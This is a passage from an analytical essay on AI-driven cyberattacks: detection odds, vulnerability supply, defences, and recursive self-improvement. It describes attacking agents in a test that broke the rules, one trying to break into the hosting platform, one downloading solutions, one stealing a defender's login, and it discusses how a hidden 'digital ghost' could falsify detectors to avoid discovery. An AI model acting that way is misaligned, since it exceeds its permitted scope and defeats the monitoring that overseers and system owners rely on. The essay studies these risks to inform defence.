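The attack continues after the other 85% of attempts, so an attacker who makes at most *n* attempts has a (1/3)(1 − 0.85ⁿ) chance of success. The next table compares this with the chance of success against a private copy, where nobody can detect the attempts.

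| Most attempts allowed | Success on the live target | Success on a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 19% | 23% |
| 10 | 27% | 40% |
| 20 | 32% | 64% |
| 50 | 33% | 92% |

Allowing the agent more than about 20 attempts makes almost no difference on the live target. The attack lasts fewer than seven attempts on average, so the agent rarely gets to use the extra ones.

Learning from failures helps an agent, but detection still reduces the gain. If each failure adds 5 percentage points to the next attempt's chance of success, as in the earlier example of a learning agent, the overall chance of success on the live target rises from 33% to about 61%. When nobody could detect the agent, its chance of success within ten attempts was 97%.

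Preparation can help more. If practice on a copy raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 50% before the attack begins, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time (0.50 / 0.60 ≈ 0.83). Private practice can therefore raise the limit considerably, though it can't remove it.

The calculation assumes that defenders react at once, which they often don't. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool's traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms, but that its speed leaves defenders little time to respond. Suppose the attacker can make *m* more attempts between the alarm and the response. The chance of success becomes

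1/3 + (2/3)(1 − 0.95ᵐ)

If the defenders take an hour to react and a person makes two attempts in that time, the attacker's chance of success is about 40%. An agent with the same skill and stealth that makes 20 attempts in that hour succeeds 76% of the time. This is probably the clearest way speed alone makes an attacker more dangerous. Defenders can undo most of this effect by reacting in three minutes instead of an hour, if they can automate the response safely.

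Attempts on live systems can also reveal an attacker's methods. Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoys that look like ordinary targets and record attacks. On 17 October 2026, one decoy recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell vulnerabilities, four days before their public disclosure. Between 3 October and 5 November, the decoys also captured requests from ARTEX agents, including the working memory of agents in real campaigns. Detailed notes that help an agent learn from its mistakes are just as useful to a defender who obtains them. Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents recorded on other systems.

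### Tests with active defenders

AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, had no active defenders, so tests on them can't measure how much a defender reduces an attacking agent's chances. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an experiment that tried to measure this. The company worked with the University of Naples Federico II and CYBER RANGES, which builds simulated networks. They let one agent change passwords, close network ports and respond to intrusions while another attacked.

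The attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases without a defender, depending on the environment, and in 0% to 55% with one. In several military-style environments, the defender stopped every attack. The company's own small model finished its initial work securing the network in 3 to 5 minutes, while a large cloud model took 4 to 15.

The direction of this result is easy to believe, but its size is less certain. Alias Robotics sells defensive AI and CYBER RANGES sells the kind of simulation used in the test, so both benefit from a large effect. The two ranges of percentages also don't show how far the success rate fell in any one environment. A defender in a laboratory can close a port without disrupting anyone's work, but in a hospital the same action might cut doctors off from patient records, so the staff would have to limit what the agent may do.

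Adding defensive software can give an attacker more to attack. The defending agent changed the network's passwords but mistakenly left factory passwords on its own monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in the logs and took over the network.

Some of the attacking agents ignored the rules. One tried to break into the platform that hosted the laboratory, and another downloaded published solutions. A third read the defender's instructions and stole its login details. The third agent's actions might count as skill in a real attack, but what the first two did is better evidence about the test than about attacking a company.

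### Eighteen arguments about attack and defence

Defence is hard to assess partly because attackers and defenders have different advantages. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed other people's arguments about these advantages and listed nine for each side. The two entries in each row below do not correspond to each other.

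| Said to favour defenders | Said to favour attackers |
|---|---|
| They decide how their systems are built | They need only one success |
| They can recover from attacks | They choose the target |
| They can observe their own networks | They choose the time |
| They can provide resources locally | They choose the goal |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defence has to be reliable |
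| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalating a conflict | Defence has systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defence has systemic vulnerabilities |

Lohn concluded that the subject has too many parts for a single answer about which side AI will help, and he called his assessments preliminary. The 2026 cases allow a few guesses about individual rows. Faster agents weaken the argument that attacks take time. An attacker who can run hundreds of agents has less reason to worry about being outnumbered. Attackers' illegitimacy still makes closed models harder for them to use, but open-weight models and stolen keys reduce that disadvantage. Defenders' ability to observe their own networks seems the least weakened, since a better model doesn't stop a monitor on another machine from recording its traffic.

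The arguments that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence can both be true, at different stages of an attack. Suppose a company has 20 possible entrances and each has a 5% chance of letting the attacker in. If the chances are independent, at least one entrance works with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the attacker must then pass five internal barriers, with an 80% chance of getting past each, the chance of reaching the goal falls to 0.64 × 0.8⁵, or about 21%.

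A company can therefore fail to keep attackers out of its network and still protect its most important data. Better AI might matter most at the barriers inside the network. An agent that raised its chance of passing each one from 80% to 95% would reach its goal about half the time, even if it got no better at finding a way in.

### Hiding from every detector

Besides passing five barriers, Wittkotter's digital ghost would have to remain hidden indefinitely on a very large number of machines. The commenter who objected to this in 2022 agreed that someone could build a dangerous hacking AI, but thought Wittkotter overestimated how well it could hide. There are many kinds of devices and detectors, so the software would have to deceive all of them or keep any discovery from becoming widely known.

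Wittkotter replied that there are thousands or at most tens of thousands of different detection set-ups. He also argued that a ghost with control of a machine could make the detectors on it report false results, and that operators usually accept the data they see.

His first point helps less than it seems to. If 10,000 independent set-ups each had a 0.1% chance of detecting a piece of software, at least one would almost certainly detect it. For the software to have at least even odds of escaping them all, each set-up's chance of detecting it would have to be no more than about one in 14,000. Real set-ups are not independent, since many use the same products, so a method that defeats one may defeat thousands. But shared products also help defenders, because one update from a product's maker can protect many set-ups.

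The point about false results applies more strongly to detectors on the infected machine than to a separate device that records network traffic, which is harder to fool because the ghost doesn't control it. Software that never communicates would avoid detection by such a device, but it also couldn't send out stolen data or receive new instructions.

But an ordinary attacker doesn't need to meet Wittkotter's standard and can avoid much of the problem by attacking many targets. If each attack has a one-in-three chance of succeeding before it is detected, ten independent attacks have a 98% chance of at least one success. This is enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company pays, but it doesn't help a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

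Attacking many targets makes some success almost certain, but it also makes secrecy nearly impossible. In the same example, the chance that none of the ten detects the attack is (1/3)¹⁰, about one in 59,000. One victim that recognises an attack can warn the others, and the FBI's alert on ARTEX included technical signs that organisations could search for.

An attacker interested in one target can wait longer between attempts instead. Suppose that waiting a week reduces the chance of detection from 10% to 1% per attempt. The overall chance of success rises from 33% to 83%, since 0.05 / 0.06 ≈ 0.83. An automated attack doesn't depend on a person's patience, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for European Union institutions, noted that ARTEX can work through long sequences of attempts without the limits of manual testing. But at one attempt a week, the attack would last about 17 weeks on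 average. Meanwhile, the owner might install a patch, replace a machine or change the passwords, and the attacker would have to learn about the network again.

Attackers can also look for systems that almost nobody monitors. The FBI found ARTEX especially good at attacking supplier portals, old services, employee tools and other systems that get less attention than a company's main products. The agents that stole iPhone certificates exploited services that required no login and passwords written into programs, along with more serious flaws. Some of the Korean institutions had no multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

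These weaknesses explain how cheap models using ordinary methods could do so much damage. They are also among the easiest for owners to correct, and CERT-EU recommends multifactor authentication for all critical services. As more owners follow that advice, attackers will have to turn to better-defended targets, where they need better exploits and face a greater risk of detection.

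## Whether exploitable flaws run out

Once owners close the easy ways in, attackers need exploits for well-maintained software. How long they can keep finding these depends on how many flaws the software contains, how quickly defenders remove them and how quickly new ones appear.

### Sparse or dense

Researchers have argued for about twenty years over whether software flaws are *sparse* or *dense*. If they are sparse, each fix leaves noticeably fewer for attackers, and enough work could remove nearly all of them. If they are dense, there are so many that fixing a few hundred hardly matters.

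If an attacker secretly knows one flaw in a program, and the defenders find and fix 200 of its flaws at random, their chance of removing the attacker's flaw depends on how many the program contained. If it contained 400 flaws, the chance is 50%. If it contained 100,000, the chance is 0.2%, and the attacker could easily find another flaw if that one were fixed.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* is the best-known support for the view that exploitable flaws are dense. His data could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years, in which case finding and fixing them would do little to improve its quality. But the database he used didn't reliably record when each flaw had entered the code, so old flaws could be mistaken for new ones.

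*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, where there is always another one between any two, as with fractions. But an attacker doesn't need an endless supply, because a finite one won't run out if developers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them.

### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

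*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested Rescorla's result with better data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter went through old versions of the code by hand to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the first version they studied.

The supply of these original flaws shrank. People reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The expected rate of reports fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end. However, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of those reported during the study.

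The study couldn't measure how many people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were, so part of the decline could reflect a loss of interest. The 67.6% figure is also only a rough guide. It comes from the only one of seven statistical models that fit the data, and in that type of model the expected number of reports keeps growing forever, but ever more slowly.

A follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the web browser Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. Defenders can therefore deplete the flaws in code that stays the same, at least slowly, but most software keeps changing.

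### How long a zero-day lasts

If flaws are sparse, two groups searching the same program should often find the same ones. Suppose that one group finds *A* flaws, another finds *B*, and *C* of them are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the groups search independently, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

If two groups each found 100 flaws, with 40 in common, the estimated total would be about 250. With only one in common, it would be 10,000.

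*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND, measured this kind of overlap for real zero-days, using a private group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says the group's members were active in the white and grey markets for exploits, so the records offer a rare view of flaws that their finders kept secret.

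| Time after the group found a flaw | Share that others found and made public |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.7% |
| The whole 14 years of data | 40% |

The average zero-day lasted 6.9 years before it became public. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5.

These figures seem to favour the dense position, but Ablon points out that there may be either a great many flaws or only a few that are very hard to find. If there are only a few, an AI that searches better could use them up, and secret stockpiles of exploits would quickly lose their value, whereas if there are far too many to use up, it will mostly find more.

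Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. Ablon could compare the group's flaws only with publicly known ones, so the study can't show how often two groups secretly held the same flaw.

### Ten doublings, ten increments

Until recently, the main automatic way to find flaws was *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and recording which ones make it fail. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk asked how many more flaws a searcher finds by adding machines. They fuzzed nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of computing time.

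Finding the same flaws faster turned out to be cheap. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds them in half the time. But finding additional flaws in the same time is very expensive, because each doubling of machines adds only about the same number of new ones. If each doubling adds *k*, then *M* times as many machines find

*k* × log₂ *M*

additional flaws. For *k* = 3, the formula gives:

| Machines, compared with the start | Doublings | Additional flaws |
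|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 3 |
| 32 times | 5 | 15 |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 30 |
| 1,048,576 times | 20 | 60 |

Going from one machine to 1,024 adds only ten increments of three flaws. The last of those increments alone requires 512 more machines.

The reason is similar to the one behind the repeated-sampling law. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

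*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

A fuzzer usually needs about 1/*pᵢ* inputs to find flaw *i*, where *pᵢ* is the chance that a single input reveals it. Böhme and Falk think these probabilities roughly follow a power law, with a few common flaws and a very large number of rare ones. In their simulations, about as many flaws had a probability between one in a million and one in two million as between one in a billion and one in two billion. Each doubling of the inputs then lets the fuzzer find about the same number of new flaws.

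The evidence for the law is less direct than "four years of computing" suggests. The researchers recorded ordinary runs and calculated what would have happened if everything had gone faster, rather than running thousands of machines. They assumed no losses from coordinating the machines, but such losses would mean new flaws take even more computing to find, so a fully accurate calculation would probably not improve the attacker's prospects. Their direct count of vulnerabilities came from only 25 programs, each with a known flaw.

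### What a better search method changes

Böhme and Falk's law assumes that the searcher keeps using the same fuzzer. Better methods break this assumption by changing the probabilities, as several security practitioners pointed out when the researchers asked for comments.

Making a fuzzer ten times faster has about the same effect as using ten times as many machines, or 3.3 more doublings, which adds only about ten flaws in the example above. A new method helps much more if it makes the rarest flaws easier to find. Fuzzers missed one Firefox flaw for years because it appeared only when a table on a web page had an extreme number of rows. A random input has almost no chance of containing such a table, but someone reading the code can see that the space reserved for a number is too small.

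DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that they found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, but DARPA's organisers had planted those flaws.

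The organisers planted 70 flaws, and the systems together found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43. Nobody knows what share of the natural flaws in a real program a search has found, because the total is unknown. The systems also found 18 natural flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, so earlier searches of those programs had missed some.

### Firefox in April 2026

Firefox is the clearest example of what happens when a much better searcher examines code that experts and fuzzers have worked on for years. Anthropic first had Claude Opus 4.6 search it for two weeks, and the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

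Mozilla then built its own system around Anthropic's models. It gives each agent a specific file to search and requires a test that reproduces any problem the agent reports. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, this search led to 271 fixes in a single release, Firefox 150. In 2025, Mozilla had usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down as follows:

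| How people found the bugs | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Some of the flaws found in Firefox were 15 or 20 years old. New flaws had seemed scarce there because the people and tools searching until then had found few. How common flaws seem therefore depends partly on who or what is searching for them.

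SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* raised doubts about the count because the official list for the release credited only three entries to Claude. Mozilla replied that it groups bugs found by its own staff, so three other entries on the list covered 316 bugs in total. The articles on the release also noted that totals like the 271 can include precautionary changes and bugs in code that no attacker could exploit.

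The second doubt has more force. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, but it bases these ratings on the kind of error and doesn't build exploits to check them. Even a high-severity bug is usually not enough alone to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox. The total is good evidence that many memory errors and similar faults remained, but not that there were 271 ways to break into someone's computer.

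### Mozilla's case that defenders can win

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* draws a very optimistic conclusion from this work, that "the defects are finite" and defenders will be able to find them all. It argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find but machines couldn't. An attacker could spend months of expert work finding one such flaw, while defenders could not afford to search everything that thoroughly. If AI makes every flaw cheap to find, the attacker loses this advantage.

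The argument depends on AI being able to find every flaw an attacker could. Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't. It also says the model found nothing an elite researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that later models will discover flaws beyond human understanding, because people designed Firefox in parts they could reason about. Both observations come from one program and one generation of models, so they don't rule out the next generation finding another large group of flaws.

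*The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by the security company AISLE, accepts that the number of flaws is finite but argues that we are far from finding them all. It argues that each better tool brings a new group of rare flaws within reach, which is why years of automated testing did not find every flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The Firefox figures show that there were hundreds of flaws to find, but not whether the supply is running out. The best evidence of depletion would be finding fewer flaws each time the same model searched with the same budget. It would also help to know how many of the 271 flaws another model found independently. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet exhausted the supply. GPT-6 Astra's zero-day in a common browser's engine suggests that at least one browser still had exploitable flaws that autumn.

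But defenders don't have to find every flaw to make attacks much harder. Suppose taking over a browser requires an exploitable flaw in each of three independent layers. If fixes reduce the attacker's chance of having one in each layer from 50% to 20%, the chance of having all three falls from 12.5% to 0.8%.

### New code

Developers add new flaws while others remove the old ones. If they add *a* flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a share *r* of those present each month, the number of flaws settles where the two balance:

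*N* = *a* / *r*

If the program gains 20 new flaws a month and 2% of its existing flaws are fixed each month, it ends up with about 1,000 flaws. Fixing 10% a month instead reduces that to 200. If developers then use AI to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the number rises to 400. In this model the supply of flaws never runs out, but better searching can make it much smaller.

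AI-written code could affect both numbers. Mozilla's article warns that as AI writes more of a program, the program may grow too complex for people to understand, and its flaws may then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve. But AI can also search a change for flaws before it reaches users. Mozilla planned to scan new code as developers submit it, which would reduce *a* as well as raise *r*.

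New features can also make software less secure. In the OpenBSD study, code added in the second version examined had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 8.6 for code from the first. The second version introduced encryption software, which probably attracted more scrutiny, so the difference doesn't prove that the programmers had become careless.

### Fixed flaws on unfixed machines

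A patch protects only the machines that have it. It can help attackers at first, since they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update.

In RAND's collection, people developed more than 70% of the exploits within a month. AI may cut this to hours, which would leave owners much less time to install patches. As a rough illustration, suppose owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. Half of the machines would still be vulnerable to an exploit that appears 30 days after the patch is released, compared with 98% for one that appears after a day.

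| Time for half the remaining machines to get the patch | Exploit ready after | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 42 days |
| 10 days | 1 day | 13 days |

Average exposure here means the average number of days a machine is vulnerable to a working exploit. Faster exploit writing nearly doubles it, but patching three times as fast brings it below its original level. Many owners could patch that fast on laptops and browsers, which can update themselves. A hospital or factory may have to test a patch first and wait until it can stop a machine.

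Some machines never get a patch because the maker no longer supports their software. RAND calls flaws in such products "immortal", and Ablon suggests that offensive teams consider using them. Attackers can break into these machines with old exploits, without improving them, and finding every flaw in the current version doesn't protect machines that run an old one. Their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the network.

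### Ways in that need no programming error

An intruder with a valid password can enter a system even if its code is perfect. Perfect code also doesn't keep intruders out when an administrator gives every employee access to a private database, or leaves the factory password on a controller, as in Booz Allen's laboratory. These mistakes recur when people set up new machines or change old ones, so fixing the software's code doesn't eliminate them.

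Deception works on a large organisation even if it rarely fools any one person. If each of 5,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of giving a password to a convincing stranger, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A language model can write 5,000 personal messages cheaply. Training might halve each person's chance of being fooled, but the chance that at least one employee gives out a password would still be about 92%.

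Owners can do better by limiting what an attacker can gain from a single mistake. Some physical security keys work only with the genuine website, so an employee can't accidentally use one on an imitation. An attacker could still trick the help desk into replacing the key, or could steal a session after the employee logs in, but these attacks usually take more effort and give defenders more chances to notice.

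### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also design software so that a type of flaw can't occur, and then the number of individual flaws of that type no longer matters. For example, researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering certain basic objects that the browser's privileged code relied on, so Mozilla prevented changes to those objects by default. Mozilla later recorded many failed attempts by AI agents to escape this way.

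Memory-safe languages do the same for a much larger class of flaws, the memory errors common in C and C++ programs. Rust, for example, prevents most of these errors by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when the error would occur. The potential gain is large because these errors cause a large share of the serious vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs.

The share of security bugs that are memory errors varies between projects. An informal count in *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* found that most of that system's security bugs were not memory errors. Of RAND's 207 exploits, 67 used errors in a program's logic, such as a faulty login check, which Rust doesn't generally prevent.

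Rust also can't guarantee the safety of code that a program generates while it runs. Browsers compile web code into machine instructions to make it faster, and one of the Firefox flaws came from a mistaken comparison in that process. A compiler written in Rust could contain the same mistake. Rewriting old software is also slow. Mozilla has used Rust for years but says it can't halt all other work to replace decades of C++.

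Attackers look for other types of flaw when one becomes less useful. RAND's records show that new protections around 2007 led exploit writers to switch from one kind of memory error to another. If defenders remove 70% of a program's flaws, an attacker who needs only one can still look for it among the remaining 30%, but may take much longer to find one that is usable.

### What a proof covers

*Formal verification* goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that controls the memory and other resources each program may use. In 2009, an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's C code matches its specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, that code contains none of the usual kinds of memory error, so even the most skilled attacker cannot find one.

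The original proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as described, and that the start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level instructions were right. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof doesn't rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes. Programs that run on seL4 can also still have flaws, although seL4 can isolate a faulty program from the others.

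Most software has no such proof, mainly because producing one takes so much work. The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years verifying about 8,700 lines of C. Of those, 11 went on the proof itself and the rest on tools and methods that others could reuse. If the proof work grew only in proportion to the amount of code, a program with ten million lines would need more than 12,000 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because large programs have more interacting parts and often lack a clear description of what they should do.

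AI could considerably reduce the cost of proving that software meets its specification. A small, trusted program can check each proof, which gives defenders a strong verifier. An agent can keep trying until a proof passes, without a person reading every attempt. But people still have to decide what the specification should require, and a valid proof of the wrong requirement can leave a system open to attack.

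### What sound cryptography prevents

With good encryption, an attacker who knows everything about the method except the key still can't read the message. Even much faster machines couldn't try all 2²⁵⁶ keys of a 256-bit cipher, because a conventional computer at room temperature has to use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit. At that minimum, erasing just one bit per key would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 10²² years. Greater skill at guessing doesn't help, because a well-made key has no pattern to learn.

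An attacker could get round this limit by discovering a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has proved that everyday ciphers have none, and confidence in them comes mainly from decades of failed attempts to find one. An AI much better at mathematics than people might succeed. A large enough quantum computer would also break several widely used methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, so organisations are replacing them. But the best known general quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key to a 256-bit cipher.

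The *one-time pad* is an encryption method that no attacker can break without the key. It combines a message with a secret, completely random key that is at least as long as the message, and the two sides use each key only once. Every message of the same length is then equally consistent with the encrypted text, so even an attacker with unlimited skill and computing power learns nothing from that text except the message's length. Few people use one-time pads because sharing such long keys safely is difficult, and an attacker can still steal the key from either side.

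## Whether the improvement can speed itself up

Attackers will probably have flaws to exploit as long as developers keep adding code, so a shortage of flaws need not stop the improvement. But the fourth premise also requires AI to keep getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. In the strongest version of the claim, each better system helps build the next one sooner, so progress keeps getting faster.

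### Where the recent gains came from

The largest gains in hacking ability that testers measured in 2026 came with new general models from big laboratories. Help Net Security notes that both models that solved Zero Energy are general-purpose language models, not specialised hacking systems. Digital Watch reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, concluded that the gains were not limited to a single family of models. Irregular found a similar jump on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish and recover from failures on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

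Agents that rewrote their own scaffolds also improved, but SelfOp's guide levelled off after about eight rounds. Nobody ran the self-training experiment for a second round. The public evidence therefore suggests that general models are the main source of progress, though it can't rule out that a government or company is secretly running a self-improving hacking agent.

Comparing two finished general models also can't show how much of the improvement came from a larger training run, more practice on security tasks or better research methods. If AI did part of the research, some self-improvement may already have taken place inside the laboratories, with better hacking as a by-product.

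### A model of growth

A simple equation shows what it would take for this process to speed itself up. Let *A* be the ability of the best AI systems on some scale where doubling makes sense, such as the length of the tasks they can complete. Suppose that it grows at the proportional rate

*k* · *R*ᵐ · *A*⁻ᵇ

where *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *m* measures the returns to effort. With *m* = 0.5, twice as much effort makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *b* = 0.5 and constant effort, the rate falls by 29% each time ability doubles.

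If people do the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady. If AI supplies the effort instead, so that *R* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*m* − *b*). Growth accelerates if *m* is greater than *b*, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if *m* is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*b* − *m*) times as long as the previous one.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months, a little less than the 4.7 months AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

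| Length of each doubling compared with the last | *m* − *b* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 0.32 | 1.6 months | 16 days | 18 months |
| The same | 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.25 times | −0.32 | 9.8 months | 30 months | 133 months |

In the first case, all the doublings that will ever happen fit into

4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + ... = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

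so on paper, ability passes every level before the end of the second year.

That can't happen in reality. The fiftieth doubling would take about three minutes and the hundredth about three milliseconds, and nobody can train or test a large model in three milliseconds. The equation leaves out the time and energy that each round of research needs for its calculations, and the months it takes to build new computers.

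But the physical argument shows only that doublings cannot keep getting shorter forever. If the shortest useful experiment took one day, they would keep getting shorter until about the twenty-third, by which time ability would have grown more than four-million-fold. Rapid growth could therefore end far short of infinity and still overwhelm everyone's defences.

The third case also has no ceiling, but improvement is much slower, with about 12 doublings in 20 years compared with 60 in the steady case.

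### Whether research has to wait for computers

The assumption that research effort grows in proportion to ability is doubtful, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents models in which even fully automated research can fizzle out if ideas get harder to find or if an input other than intelligence runs short.

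Experiments use a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments. If a share *f* of the time a project takes is waiting that AI can't shorten, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with many processors. With *f* = 0.3, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the project 2.7 times. Making the rest a hundred times faster speeds up the project 3.3 times, which is close to the maximum.

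Whitfill and Wu (2025) suggested that AI researchers may need more experimental computing to make use of their extra thinking. They tried to measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research, using changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Separately, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better training algorithms have helped mostly at large scale, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing would gain less from them.

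Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula for capability,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *A* here is the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* stays at 100, improving *A* from 1 to 100 raises *C* from 100 to 10,000. Any further improvement in *A* adds nothing until somebody provides more computing.

A good reply to the point about experiments is that more efficient algorithms let each experiment use less computation, so the same chips can run more of them, and a better researcher wastes fewer. This would reduce *f* over time. It helps less if an improvement's benefit appears only in a very large training run, as Gundlach and colleagues describe.

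Data could be another constraint. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Ho and colleagues (2024) argue instead that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. In hacking, AI may help supply the data, since it can already build practice targets and check many of the results automatically.

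In a METR note (2026), staff members Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list shortages of data, experiments and computing power for training among the reasons an acceleration might fade. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. Whitfill's view is notable because he also co-wrote the earlier paper on computing power for experiments.

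Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It accepts that models will become central to building their successors but expects friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential. It argues that the more computing and agents a laboratory uses on a problem, the more effort it will lose to repetition. That means a small *m* in the growth model.

Progress can also come in spurts because AI doesn't help equally with every part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the basic routines that run calculations on a chip. If these already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, even a perfect AI engineer can only double their efficiency. The laboratory then has to find its next gain elsewhere, perhaps in the design of the model, where testing an idea takes longer.

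In practice, computing power isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better models earn money, which pays for more chips, which help to train better models. This loop can accelerate progress even if software research alone can't, but only as fast as companies can build factories and power stations and get planning permission. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

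### How strong the loop was

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI contributes enough to AI research for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing. This condition matters because all of these inputs have been growing fast. If a laboratory triples its staff and chips every year, it may well progress faster, and nobody could tell from the speed alone whether AI had caused it.

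Their estimate has four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that a laboratory needs a third as much computing to train a model of given ability. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. Doubling the effort has therefore gone with doubling the efficiency.
2. Twice the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.
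3. To sustain the loop without outside help, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort. This comes to about 15% more effort for each point.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, up from no clear effect at the start. That is about 9% per point.

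At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the next turn of the loop is weaker. In the growth model, *m* and *b* would be about equal, but *R* would grow more slowly than *A*. On this estimate, AI was speeding up its own development, but that development would not have kept accelerating without more staff and chips.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If staff were twice as productive instead, the gain would be about 4% per point. But they also cite a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Whether the gain exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and researchers' estimates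 of that differ by a factor of three. The gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the latest value.

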